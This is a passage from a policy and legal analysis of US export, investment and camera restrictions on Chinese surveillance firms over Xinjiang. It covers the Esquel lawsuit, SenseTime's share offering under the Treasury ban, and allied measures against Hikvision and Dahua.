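BIS made a small exception to its presumption of denial for protective and detection equipment, such as gear against chemical or biological agents, and said it would consider those licences case by case. When it listed five more electronics companies over Xinjiang in March 2023, it applied the presumption of denial without that exception.

### What the companies were said to have done

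Since the notice had no details, the public case against each company came from journalists. CSIS collected their reports at the time.

| Company | Allegations in press reports by October 2019 |
|---|---|
| Hikvision and Dahua | Created a facial-recognition system designed to identify ethnic minorities, which they began phasing out in 2018 |
| SenseTime | Supplied software for the national surveillance system, including cameras and smart glasses that let police match faces to a state database |
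| Megvii | Worked with the government on mass-surveillance software; its Face++ product matched faces to identity photos |
| Yitu | Worked with the government on mass-surveillance software |
| iFlytek | Supplied voiceprint technology to Xinjiang police, allegedly for biometric databases; developed a pilot system to pick out targeted voices in phone calls |
| Meiya Pico | Had links to an app that police used to extract data from phones during street checks |
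| Yixin | Provided data analysis to help the authorities watch ethnic minorities |

These allegations vary in how closely they fit the charge. The report about iFlytek identifies a buyer and a use in Xinjiang. The SenseTime allegation concerns policing across China, and banks and airports also compare faces with identity photos. Police had used the phone app in other regions too. From the notice and the newspapers alone, a reader could see that all of these companies sold to Chinese police, but could find little connecting some of them to Xinjiang.

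The US government gave a fuller account in December 2021, when the Treasury put Megvii, Yitu, Meiya Pico and five other companies on the NS-CMIC List, which bars Americans from buying their traded securities. *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, the department's announcement, said that a Megvii subsidiary had developed custom software for watching minorities, and that one of its AI programs could recognise a person as Uyghur and automatically alert the authorities. It accused Yitu of helping to develop facial recognition that looked only for Uyghurs, and Meiya Pico of working on a Uyghur translation tool that let officials scan devices for criminal content. It also said Megvii had exported facial-recognition software to Thailand and Pakistan. iFlytek was not among the eight.

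If these later allegations are accurate, the 2019 listings of Megvii and Yitu had a much stronger basis than Commerce disclosed. The committee may well have had the evidence in 2019 and withheld it, since nothing obliged it to publish. But the order of events matters for whether the listings would hold up in court. The companies were penalized first, and three of them were publicly accused of specific conduct two years later. A case about cotton would determine whether a court would object to that sequence.

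### A textile mill sues

In July 2020 Commerce added 11 more Chinese companies to the Entity List over Xinjiang. One was Changji Esquel, a spinning mill belonging to Esquel Group, one of the world's largest shirtmakers. Commerce accused it of using the forced labour of Muslim minorities. Esquel denied ever using forced labour and sued in Washington in 2021.

Esquel's *Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021) alleged "devastating economic and reputational" harm. According to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2021), Esquel blamed the listing for the closure of its factories in Mauritius and for cuts in Sri Lanka and China that put thousands out of work. These are a litigant's claims, and there were other causes, including the US ban on imports of all Xinjiang cotton in January 2021. The listing only restricts what American goods a spinning mill in Xinjiang can buy, which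 alone would probably not close a shirt factory in Mauritius. A likelier explanation is that clothing brands avoided Esquel because of the accusation against it, not because of the licence rule.

Esquel came close to getting off the list without a ruling. On July 31, 2021, the committee agreed to remove the mill on certain conditions, which the South China Morning Post called a rare victory. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so the State and Defense departments must have agreed. Esquel Group (2021) announced at the end of August that talks with Commerce had failed despite its good-faith efforts, and it went back to court. The episode suggests that officials were willing to negotiate over a human-rights listing, at least with a shirtmaker, but it doesn't show that they would do the same for a company selling facial recognition to police.

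The trial judge then refused to suspend the listing. Esquel complained, in a statement quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US judge rejects Esquel Group’s request to remove Xinjiang unit*, that the court had not fully explained its decision. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later issued its full opinion, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2021), on November 4. Esquel appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to government agencies.

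### How the appeals court read the statute

Changji's main argument was that Commerce could list companies only for the dangers named in section 4811(2)(A) of title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA. In section 4813(a)(2), Congress directed the commerce secretary to list foreign persons who endanger the country's security and foreign policy, and tied that instruction to the policy in 4811(2)(A). That provision covers the spread of weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, destabilising purchases of conventional weapons, terrorism, military programmes that threaten the United States or its allies, and the disruption of critical infrastructure. It doesn't mention human rights. Congress named the protection of human rights as a purpose of export controls in a separate paragraph, 4811(2)(D), but the listing instruction doesn't refer to that paragraph.

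In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously rejected this reading, which is reasonable and would make the October 2019 listings unlawful too. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, accepted that section 4813(a)(2) does not by itself authorise listing anyone over human rights. He found the authority in section 4813(a)(16), which gives the secretary a residual power to "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", provided that no law prohibits the action.

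In paragraph (D), Congress had stated that exports should be controlled to carry out US foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy". An action that protects human rights therefore carries out the statute, so the residual power covers it. The only remaining question was whether any law prohibited such listings, and Katsas found none, because section 4813(a)(2) does not address the point. Changji's lawyers had conceded at the hearing that Commerce could probably create a separate list of human-rights abusers. After that concession, the dispute was about which list Commerce could use, not whether it could cut off exports to the mill.

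Changji argued that when Congress names some grounds for listing, it implicitly excludes the others. Katsas answered that this standard rule for interpreting statutes is weak when Congress has left an agency discretion, and weaker still in this kind of lawsuit. Changji also argued that a specific instruction should override a general one, but Katsas wrote that this rule applies only when the two conflict, and these don't. Changji claimed that the broad reading made the specific instruction pointless, but Katsas disagreed because Congress requires Commerce to list companies that pose the dangers in paragraph (A) and merely permits it to list others.

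Congress was then considering a bill to add "serious human rights abuses" to paragraph (A). Changji argued that the bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had the power. Katsas replied that the bill would settle the dispute and would turn a discretionary power into a duty.

### Why the mill needed more than a good argument

Entity List decisions are exempt from APA review, so Changji had to show, under ultra vires review, that Commerce had broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. Katsas therefore did not have to decide whether Commerce's reading was the best one. Judges have compared ultra vires claims to a "Hail Mary pass", the long, desperate throw late in an American football game.

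Changji argued that the standard should be looser where Congress had barred only APA review and not every kind of lawsuit. The court rejected that argument, as it had eleven days earlier in a case brought by the delivery company FedEx. Under ultra vires review, the government wins if the statute is ambiguous, because an ambiguous statute does not contain a clear prohibition.

Courts customarily defer to the executive on foreign affairs and on how to protect national security, and Katsas, citing the FedEx ruling, treated this as an additional layer of deference on top of the narrow standard. The judges deferred as much on forced labour as they would have on missiles, because Commerce had classified human rights as foreign policy.

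When BIS cited this ruling in its March 2023 rule, it also cited a 1979 congressional report on using export controls for "changing the human rights policy of another country". The agency's own notices from 2012 and 2014 are weaker support than they look, because they refer to "export control violations involving abuse of human rights". Read literally, that phrase covers people who break export rules in ways that involve abuse, but not a Chinese company that abuses workers or helps the police without breaking any export rule. The October 2019 listings were therefore a bigger step than BIS's account suggests, although the ruling doesn't depend on this history.

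### What the ruling left open

The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether Changji used forced labour. BIS's own regulation requires "specific and articulable facts" before a listing, and Changji argued that Commerce had offered none. Judge Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation could ever support an ultra vires claim. Even if it could, he wrote, the court had "no occasion to flyspeck" Commerce's findings or explanation, because that would restore the review that Congress had ruled out. The AI companies could therefore expect the same result if they asked a court to compare the evidence against them with the 2019 notice.

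The case was also at an early stage. The judges held only that Changji was unlikely to succeed, which was enough to deny a temporary order. The appeal did not include Changji's due process claim that the Constitution entitled it to fair treatment before the listing.

That claim may now be the most promising one for a listed company. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on its Section 1260H list, in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). The judges held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond first. James Tysse, who had lost Changji's appeal, argued the case for Hesai.

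Hesai won because its listing combined public stigma with a change in legal status, namely exclusion from some government contracts and funding. The judges traced this rule to a 1971 Supreme Court case about a police chief who posted notices in liquor shops forbidding sales to a named woman. An Entity List notice looks rather similar, since it publicly names a company and forbids suppliers to sell to it. But the ruling covers only the Pentagon's list. The government could answer that nobody has a right to American exports, and a foreign company needs substantial ties to the United States before it can claim due process. A successful claim would win the company a hearing, not removal from the list. It would also work equally well against a listing made on security grounds, because the complaint is about procedure.

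Cases about a different list show how much the choice of law matters. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, an interagency task force lists companies whose goods Customs then presumes were made with forced labour and bars from the United States. The task force acts on the same ground Commerce gave against Changji, but companies can get APA review of its decisions. Camel Group, a Chinese battery maker, asked to be removed from this list, and the task force refused. In August 2026, Judge Lisa Wang of the U.S. Court of International Trade sent the refusal back for reconsideration, though she accepted only part of the company's case (*Camel Group Co., Ltd. v. United States*, 2026).

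To defend itself, the task force had to put its evidence on the record. It had relied on a report from Sheffield Hallam University and a 2017 post from a county government's WeChat account. The post named Camel Group among the companies at a "handover ceremony" for workers from Uyghur-majority areas. Camel Group replied with employee lists and affidavits. Commerce accused Changji of much the same thing, but Changji never had a similar argument over evidence in court.

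APA review doesn't make companies likely to win. In 2024 the U.S. Court of International Trade refused to suspend the import ban on Ninestar, another Chinese company on the forced-labour list. Judges reviewing the Pentagon's list have also reached mixed decisions. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted the evidence that the drone maker received state assistance but found fault with the ruling that the public record showed a contribution to China's defence industry. Judges examined the evidence in both settings, whether the government's reason was forced labour or military ties, which they would not do under the Entity List.

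### Whether *Loper Bright* weakens the ruling

In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a fishing-industry case, that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. Since the *Chevron* ruling of 1984, courts had accepted a federal agency's reading if it was reasonable. Because Commerce's reading of ECRA is open to dispute, *Loper Bright* might seem to threaten the human-rights ground.

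Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, expects judges to keep upholding BIS's broad use of the list. But Moloney analyses the term "national security" and expressly sets aside "foreign policy", the basis for the Xinjiang listings. Applying the conclusion to human-rights listings therefore requires separate support.

That support comes mainly from the type of review. The Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA, and ECRA exempts listings from APA review. Katsas also did not rely on *Chevron*. He described ultra vires review as more favourable to the agency than *Chevron* was, so the government did not need *Chevron*'s protection. A year after *Loper Bright*, in a dispute over nuclear waste in Texas, the Supreme Court repeated the comparison of ultra vires review to a Hail Mary pass. Deference in foreign affairs also has separate origins, which Huang (2026) traces to the premise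 that the executive is better equipped, constitutionally and practically, to handle urgent security matters.

In rejecting the argument that naming some grounds excludes others, Katsas quoted an earlier ruling that Congress is presumed to leave unresolved questions to an agency's reasonable discretion. That presumption is close to the one the Supreme Court rejected in *Loper Bright* in 2024. If judges had to find the best reading of ECRA without any special deference, Changji would have a real chance, because it is odd for Congress to tie the list to paragraph (A) if Commerce may also use it for everything else in the statute. The government could still rely on the broad wording of the residual power, since *Loper Bright* allows for statutes that give agencies discretion in such terms.

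Two disputes over Treasury sanctions, which do get APA review, suggest what a change in the standard could mean. In *Van Loon* (2024), which Moloney uses as a model, a federal appeals court in the South sought the best meaning of "property" and held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. Mir Rahman Rahmani, a former Afghan official, and his son argued that *Loper Bright* required a fresh look at who counts as a government official under the Global Magnitsky Act, the law behind US sanctions for abuse and corruption worldwide. The US government replied that *Loper Bright* didn't call for reopening their case (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

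So the human-rights ground looks safe as long as Congress exempts Entity List decisions from APA review, but it would be open to serious challenge if Congress allowed that review again. Security listings would be safer then, because paragraph (A) explicitly names military threats and weapons. Even a company that defeated a human-rights listing might gain little, because, as Changji conceded, Commerce could probably put the company on a new list with the same licence rule.

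### What allied governments did

In July 2020 the United States froze the assets of several officials over the abuses in Xinjiang, including Chen Quanguo, the region's Communist Party secretary, and sanctioned the regional police bureau. Its partners the EU, Britain and Canada sanctioned four officials in a coordinated action on March 22, 2021. They also sanctioned the police bureau of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs farms, factories and towns in the region. Commerce had already listed that bureau in October 2019.

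The overlap makes the omission of the companies more significant. Seventeen months after Washington publicly accused eight technology companies and twenty police bodies, its closest partners cited the same abuses but sanctioned only one of the police bodies and none of the companies. The lack of a suitable law cannot fully explain this, because the EU's human-rights regime, then three months old, allows sanctions on organisations and was used against the police bureau. Sanctioning a company with European customers and suppliers would cost Europe more, and every member state had to agree. Joining in also brought retaliation from Beijing, which on the same day sanctioned ten Europeans, including members of the European Parliament, and four organisations.

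None of the three partners is known to have imposed an export ban on Megvii, Yitu or iFlytek over Xinjiang. Since 2021, EU export rules have let governments require a licence for surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression. But governments apply these rules to particular exports and don't publish a blacklist of buyers as Commerce does. An official who quietly refused a licence for a sale to Yitu would leave little public trace, so the absence of allied listings does not prove that allied exports continued.

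American re-export rules also limited what the companies could buy abroad, without any decision by an allied government. Several allied governments later acted against Hikvision and Dahua, often citing security.

### Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek after the listing

iFlytek had traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange since 2008 and sold speech software to schools, hospitals and consumers as well as police. Megvii and Yitu were loss-making start-ups that had relied on private investment and wanted to sell shares to the public.

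Megvii applied to list its shares in Hong Kong in August 2019, six weeks before Commerce added it to the Entity List. Goldman Sachs, one of the banks arranging the sale, announced after Commerce acted that it was reconsidering its role. No American rule then prevented a bank from working on the offering, because the Entity List covers goods and technology, not securities. Goldman's doubts are therefore some of the better evidence that the accusation itself had an effect. The Hong Kong application lapsed in early 2020. Megvii applied in Shanghai in 2021 and won the exchange's approval that year, but withdrew in 2024 while still waiting for regulators to register the offering. Yitu applied in Shanghai in late 2020 and gave up in mid-2021.

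The blacklist alone probably doesn't explain what happened to Megvii and Yitu, because Cloudwalk, which also makes facial-recognition software, went public in Shanghai in May 2022 despite similar restrictions. It was added to the Entity List in 2020 and was one of the eight companies in the Treasury's December 2021 announcement, in which officials accused it of tracking Uyghurs and Tibetans. SenseTime had raised money in Hong Kong some months before Cloudwalk's listing. Neither American list stopped Chinese investors from buying, and Shanghai was at the time tightening its scrutiny of companies with large losses. The American measures probably delayed Megvii and Yitu and cost them foreign money, but their finances and Chinese regulators seem at least as important to the outcome.

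iFlytek grew throughout. It reported revenue of about 10 billion yuan for 2019 and about 23 billion for 2024. That doesn't mean the listing was harmless, since iFlytek might have grown faster with free access to American chips, and it has had to build its large language models on processors from Huawei. CSIS had expected the loss of American chips to hurt some of the listed companies at least in the short term. But speech recognition for Chinese classrooms doesn't depend on foreign buyers or foreign goodwill, so an accusation that put off Western partners cost iFlytek little where it earned its money.

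The effect of the listings' human-rights ground is easier to see at universities. On October 9, 2019, the day the listings took effect, Bloomberg reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was reviewing a joint project with SenseTime because of them, according to WorldECR's *Chinese companies added to Entity List for Uighur abuse role* (2019). SenseTime said it was "deeply disappointed" and was developing a code of ethics for AI. MIT ended a research partnership with iFlytek in early 2020.

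Even here, the effect of the human-rights ground is hard to separate from the effect of the licence requirement. As Covington warned exporters, releasing controlled technology to a listed company's representatives now required a licence, wherever those representatives were, so a university lawyer had reason to review such a project even if nobody on campus cared about Xinjiang. MIT had also introduced stricter reviews of projects linked to China in the spring of 2019, months before the listings. A university that dropped iFlytek when no American technology was at stake, or that kept working with a Chinese company listed on military grounds, would provide clearer evidence of the human-rights ground's effect.

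Later American measures make it even harder to isolate the effect of the human-rights allegations on Yitu and Megvii. Americans have been barred from buying traded securities of either company since December 2021, and the Pentagon has since named both as Chinese military companies. An investor who avoids Yitu today could be reacting to the Uyghur allegations, the alleged military ties or the legal bans. The best period for studying the human-rights reason by itself is therefore the 26 months between October 2019, when Commerce made its accusation, and December 2021, when the securities ban began.

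## SenseTime: a human-rights charge on a military investment list

In December 2021 the US Treasury made much the same human-rights accusation against SenseTime as Commerce had in 2019, but used a different tool, an investment ban first designed to keep American money away from companies tied to China's military. The case therefore combines a human-rights reason with a security instrument. Treasury acted on the day SenseTime was due to price its initial public offering, so investors' immediate reaction is easier to trace than in most cases.

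### How repression became a ground for an investment ban

The ban began in November 2020 with Executive Order 13959, which covered only companies with alleged military ties. President Biden rewrote it in June 2021 as Executive Order 14032, keeping the finding of a military threat and adding one about surveillance. Read literally, the new finding treats any use of Chinese surveillance technology outside China as a threat to the United States, and the technology inside China as a threat if it facilitates "repression or serious human rights abuse".

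A company can be listed if it works or has worked in a covered sector, or if it owns or is owned by a company that qualifies. Officials do not have to prove that anyone suffered abuse or that the company has ever dealt with the army. The law therefore does not require a listing notice to include a human-rights accusation, and Treasury could have listed SenseTime simply for selling facial recognition to police.

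The U.S. Department of the Treasury added SenseTime to the military investment list on December 10, 2021, Human Rights Day, and gave prominence to a human-rights accusation. According to the department's *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, a SenseTime subsidiary in Shenzhen had developed facial-recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs". Treasury cited the subsidiary's patent applications, which advertised that the software could recognise Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks.

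Treasury's allegation is far more specific than anything Commerce published in 2019, but it concerns what the software could do. In the same announcement, Treasury described the Xinjiang police's data platform at length but did not accuse SenseTime of supplying it. Nor did Treasury allege that SenseTime had any military customer, despite the name of the list.

The announcement also included very different penalties for the same reason. Treasury froze the assets of two Xinjiang officials, Shohrat Zakir and Erken Tuniyaz, under its Magnitsky-style programme, but imposed only the securities ban on SenseTime.

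In its *Company Statement* (2021), SenseTime called the accusations unfounded and regretted being "caught in the middle of geopolitical tension". KrASIA's *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions* reported that the company had already told investors it made no sales to customers in Xinjiang in the first half of 2021 and that its earlier sales there, which peaked in 2019, complied with Chinese law. Even if these claims are true, they would not have kept SenseTime off the list, because the order also covers past surveillance work.

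### The share sale, before and after

SenseTime published its prospectus on December 7 and planned to sell 1.5 billion shares in Hong Kong for up to $767 million. Three days after the Treasury's announcement, it postponed the sale and promised refunds (Lau, 2021, *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment*). It reopened the sale a week later, on December 20, with the same number of shares and the same price range.

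| | Original plan | Relaunched sale |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 | HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 |
| First day of trading | December 17 | December 30 |
| American buyers | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Cornerstone investors | Included several overseas funds | Nine, almost all from mainland China |

Cornerstone investors commit to buying a fixed amount before a Hong Kong share sale opens, and normally agree to hold the shares for six months. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Giant SenseTime's Shares Pop on Delayed Hong Kong Debut* names four overseas funds that dropped out: Pleiad, WT, Focustar and Hel Ved. It also names five Chinese and Hong Kong investors that joined, which committed about $203 million of the $512 million total.

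Most of the money in SenseTime's share offering came from the Chinese state. SenseTime's *Supplemental Prospectus* (2021) lists $200 million from the Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund, a national fund approved by China's cabinet, and $150 million from an investment company owned by a Shanghai district. Two more funds set up by Shanghai's state-owned companies added $78.5 million. At the final price, these four investors bought about 58 percent of the shares on offer.

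SenseTime's existing ties to the state may have contributed to its later listing on security grounds. In 2026 the Pentagon called SenseTime a Chinese military company, partly because of an indirect affiliation with the body that supervises China's state-owned companies. That body had commissioned the Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund, but the Pentagon did not publish what the affiliation consists of. An associate of the fund already held SenseTime shares before the human-rights ban, so the ban at most deepened an existing tie.

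Foreign banks were less nervous than the foreign funds. Britain's HSBC remained one of the three sponsors, and Singapore's DBS remained an underwriter. Megvii's attempt to list in 2019 had met more resistance. Goldman Sachs had doubts, and Lau reports that local investors and activists petitioned the Hong Kong exchange to reject the listing. Megvii sent the exchange a 600-page document arguing that its ties to Xinjiang were minimal. SenseTime faced a more detailed accusation two years later, but its shares began trading within three weeks.

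### A ban on shares that did not exist

Treasury listed SenseTime Group Limited, a Hong Kong company with no publicly traded securities and no plans to issue any. The company selling shares was its parent and sole owner, SenseTime Group Inc., incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

In the supplemental prospectus, SenseTime's American law firm, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, argued that the ban did not cover the parent company's shares. OFAC's rule is that subsidiaries must be named separately, and the lawyers applied the same rule to parents. The order also bans securities that derive from a listed company's securities or give investors exposure to them. The lawyers argued that the parent's shares could not derive from the Hong Kong company's securities, because that company had no traded securities. On this reading, which seems right on the wording of the order, the ban did not block any purchase that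 Americans could otherwise have made.

Under the order, Treasury could have listed the Cayman parent on the same day with the same evidence. The order covers companies that own a surveillance business "directly or indirectly", and Treasury used that provision to list the Hong Kong company because it owned the subsidiary in Shenzhen. The Cayman parent owned the same subsidiary, one step further up the ownership chain. Officials did not explain the omission, but they may have confused two nearly identical names or been content with a warning.

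Six days later, the U.S. Treasury listed eight more Chinese technology firms, including Cloudwalk Technology Co., Ltd. It did not repeat the mistake, if it was one, in Cloudwalk's case, because it named the company that sold its own shares in Shanghai the following May. Cloudwalk therefore had no equivalent way to avoid the investment restrictions.

SenseTime had benefited from a similar gap since 2019. Commerce had put only Beijing SenseTime on the Entity List, and the law firm cited BIS guidance that a listing does not automatically apply to parents, subsidiaries or sister companies. BIS's suspended 2025 rule on affiliates would close only part of that gap, because it covers companies that a listed company owns but not its parents or sister companies.

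SenseTime nevertheless excluded Americans from the relaunched sale. It cited the "dynamic and evolving nature" of US regulations and warned investors that Treasury might later list its parent company. The listing therefore had an effect beyond what the law required. Fear of further legal action explains this better than embarrassment about the Uyghur accusation, since SenseTime still sold shares to everyone else.

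### What an index provider's letter revealed

The legal doubt lasted until January 2023, when FTSE Russell, which compiles the share indexes that many investment funds copy, announced that SenseTime was "not currently subject to US sanctions prohibiting US investors from holding shares", citing a letter from the Treasury. SenseTime's shares rose as much as 21 percent on January 27 and were up more than 35 percent by January 31, according to IPVM (2023), a publication that covers the surveillance industry.

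This episode is the best evidence in the case for separating the effect of the law from the effect of the reason behind it. The accusation about Uyghurs was the same before and after the announcement, and only the legal position had become clearer. Doubt about whether Americans could own the shares had therefore probably done much to hold the price down until then.

The 35 percent jump is an imperfect measure of that doubt, because Hong Kong shares were generally rising that month as China abandoned its Covid controls, and traders may have been buying ahead of the index funds. It also doesn't reflect the views of investors who had avoided the stock because of Xinjiang and continued to do so.

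### The ban and the market

China's own technology crackdown reduced SenseTime's share sale more than Washington's actions did. The company had initially sought at least $2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SenseTime Jumps on Debut After IPO Delayed by U.S. Sanctions* (2021). Verdict puts the later reduction at 60 percent and links it to Beijing's crackdown, which was well under way before the Treasury acted.

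After that cut, the measurable cost of being on the list was small. SenseTime sold its shares at HK$3.85, the bottom of the range, and raised HK$5.78 billion ($741 million). Selling at the top of the range would have raised another HK$210 million, or about $27 million. Verdict's higher total of HK$6.64 billion matches what SenseTime would have raised by also selling the 225 million extra shares that the terms allowed. The other visible effects were a 13-day delay and the loss of foreign buyers.

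But that calculation leaves out the value of the state funds' support. If they had not committed so much, SenseTime might have had to cut the price or abandon the sale, so Beijing may have absorbed part of the cost of the ban. A company with less political importance, or in a country with less state money, might have fared much worse under the same listing.

The early share price is also a poor guide to the effect of the sanctions. The shares rose as much as 23 percent on their first day, and by January 5 they had gained more than 120 percent, as Caixin's *SenseTime Shares More Than Double in First Week of Trading* (2022) reported. But the cornerstone investors had taken about two-thirds of the original offer, which left roughly 1.4 percent of the company for others to trade, so relatively few buyers could double the price. When the first holders became free to sell, on June 30, 2022, the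 shares lost almost half their value in a day.

### SenseTime's business up to late 2026

The 2019 Entity listing did not stop SenseTime's expansion. Its revenue grew from 3.0 billion yuan in 2019 to 4.7 billion in 2021, according to its *Annual Report 2021*. After the investment ban, revenue fell for two years and then recovered. The latest full-year figure, in Stockopedia's *SenseTime Share News*, is 5.0 billion yuan, only about 7 percent above the 2021 figure.

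Customers' unpaid bills suggest that SenseTime's poor years had a cause other than the investment ban. The ban did not stop customers from buying, and most of SenseTime's customers were Chinese. At the end of June 2026, customers owed it 3.26 billion yuan that had been outstanding for more than three years, 46 percent of all its receivables, according to Caixin's *商汤上半年营收扭亏 三年以上应收账款占比近五成* (2026). Those bills date from 2023 or earlier, when Chinese cities were short of money and were important buyers of camera software. SenseTime cut its staff from 6,113 at the end of 2021 to 2,472 at the end of 2025.

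SenseTime has since shifted mainly to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or video and the computing power to run them. In the first half of 2026, generative AI brought in 2.33 billion yuan, about 80 percent of revenue, while computer vision, which includes facial recognition, accounted for 17 percent. In November SenseTime (2026) reported revenue of 3.79 billion yuan for the first nine months, 30 percent more than a year earlier.

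SenseTime also announced its first profit since going public, 617 million yuan for the first half of 2026, after losing 1.49 billion yuan in the same half of 2025. TMTPost's *商汤的6亿利润，从哪来？* traces the profit mainly to 2.1 billion yuan of other gains, largely from selling a subsidiary and from paper gains on investments. Excluding some of these items, SenseTime lost 386 million yuan. Its operations used 764 million yuan in cash.

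On August 27, 2026, SenseTime's shares fell as low as HK$1.42, 63 percent below the 2021 offer price. TMTPost compares the company with MiniMax, a younger Chinese AI developer that earned less than a third as much revenue in the same half-year but had a market value of about HK$106 billion, against roughly HK$60 billion for SenseTime. MiniMax's revenue had grown 283 percent in a year, compared with 23 percent for SenseTime. That difference is a simpler explanation for the gap in market value than sanctions, though sanctions could explain some of it.

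American restrictions have probably affected SenseTime most by limiting its access to chips, which the investment ban does not cover. The relevant rules are Beijing SenseTime's Entity listing and the controls that the United States has applied since October 2022 to advanced AI chips for China as a whole. The countrywide controls would have affected SenseTime regardless of the accusations against it.

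SenseTime has responded by buying Chinese chips. It agreed to build AI infrastructure with Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, and in July 2026 Caixin reported that SenseTime planned five clusters of at least 10,000 domestic chips each. In the third quarter it completed a cluster that combines more than one type of accelerator, the specialised chips that run AI models, and has 10,000 in total. It has also spun off its chip business as Sunrise, which reportedly raised 2 billion yuan in August at a valuation of 20 billion yuan (TechNode, *SenseTime spinout Sunrise reportedly raises RMB2 billion at RMB20 billion valuation*, 2026).

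All this costs money, and SenseTime has kept finding it on the stock market that the Treasury tried to make harder for it to use. It has sold new shares at least four times since 2024:

- about HK$2.0 billion in 2024, according to TipRanks' *SenseTime Successfully Raises Funds Through Shares*;
- HK$2.5 billion in July 2025, at HK$1.50 a share, as The Standard reported;
- HK$3.15 billion in December 2025, at HK$1.80, partly to pay for more domestic components, according to Bamboo Works' *SenseTime to raise $405 million via share placement at 8.6% discount*;
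- HK$3.23 billion in April 2026, with HSBC as the agent, according to Slaughter and May (2026), the bank's law firm.

Together these sales raised about HK$10.9 billion, well above the proceeds of the original sale, though at half the 2021 price or less. The December 2025 sale's terms differ most from those of 2021. Reuters' *SenseTime Completes Private Placement of New Class B Shares* (2025) reported that SenseTime offered those shares to large American institutions as well as to buyers abroad. American institutions may not have bought any, but SenseTime's advisers evidently no longer thought it necessary to exclude them.

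### No matching ban and no lawsuit

No allied government is known to have barred its own investors from SenseTime's shares. Britain and Canada had a good opportunity to do so when they took part in the Treasury's Human Rights Day measures on December 10, but they acted only against targets in Burma. Nine months earlier, they and the EU had joined Washington in sanctioning Chinese officials over Xinjiang.

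The type of measure may explain this as much as the reason given for it. Allies already had powers to freeze the assets of human-rights abusers, but nothing quite like the American ban on Chinese securities. However, the EU had restricted certain Russian companies' access to its capital markets since 2014, so it knew how to write such a measure. Allies also faced different costs, since SoftBank, a Japanese company, was one of SenseTime's main investors and HSBC was earning fees from the sale. The American listing also named the wrong company, so an exact copy by an ally would have had no effect.

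SenseTime is not known to have challenged the listing in court either. It had little to gain, since the ban did not cover its shares, and a lawsuit might have prompted the Treasury to list the parent company too. It would also probably have lost. A judge reviewing the evidence under the APA would have considered whether SenseTime's subsidiary worked in surveillance technology, which would be hard for a maker of facial-recognition software to deny. The judge might never have needed to decide whether the accusation about Uyghurs was true.

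The human-rights ground has lasted politically. In a November 2025 notice, Donald Trump extended the emergency behind the ban for another year and repeated Biden's finding on repression, the same month that Commerce suspended its affiliates rule. But presidents routinely renew such emergencies, and this one also covers the military companies, so the renewal doesn't show that he would have kept the human-rights part by itself.

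The Uyghur Human Rights Project, a campaign group, asked for further sanctions on SenseTime in September 2021. In The Guardian's *US sanctioned China's top facial recognition firm over Uyghur concerns* (2022), the group's director of global advocacy, Louisa Greve, called the investment ban a big gain in leverage but wanted Washington to do more to stop people from funding abuses. The Treasury could have met part of that demand by adding one Cayman Islands company to the list, but it still had not done so more than a year later, when FTSE Russell published its conclusion.

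## Hikvision and Dahua cameras: allied restrictions and the reasons given for them

No ally is known to have copied the American measures against SenseTime, but several have restricted Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese makers of security cameras that the US Commerce Department put on the Entity List over Xinjiang in October 2019. Hikvision describes itself as the world's largest manufacturer of surveillance equipment. Both companies sold cameras to ministries, hospitals and shops in allied countries, so governments there had to decide what to do with cameras they had already installed. The cameras are much the same everywhere, so the product is unlikely to explain why governments gave different reasons for restricting them.

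### Who restricted the cameras, and why

| Date | Who acted | What the measure restricts | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | US Congress | Federal agencies' purchase and use of both firms' cameras for public safety, government facilities, critical infrastructure and other security purposes | National security |
| March 2021 | FCC | Use of FCC subsidies to buy the cameras for the same purposes (Covered List) | "Unacceptable risk to the national security of the United States" |
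| April 2021 | European Parliament | Hikvision thermal cameras in its own buildings | Risk of contributing to human-rights abuses in Xinjiang |
| November 2022 | FCC, on Congress's orders | Authorisation of new models, until the FCC approves a plan to keep them from those purposes | The same security finding |
| November 2022 | UK government | New cameras at sensitive government sites, if the maker is subject to China's intelligence law | "Threat to the UK" |
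| February 2023 | Australia | Both firms' devices at defence sites, then at other departments | Security |
| June 2025 | Canada | Hikvision's Canadian business, which must close; federal purchase and use of its products | "Injurious to national security" |
| June 2026 | FCC | Import and marketing of older models for most of the listed purposes | The same security finding |

Only the European Parliament gave human rights as its reason. Eighteen months after the American listing, it acted as a customer and removed cameras it had installed to detect fevers during the pandemic. No allied government is known to have cited Xinjiang in an official ban on either company's products.

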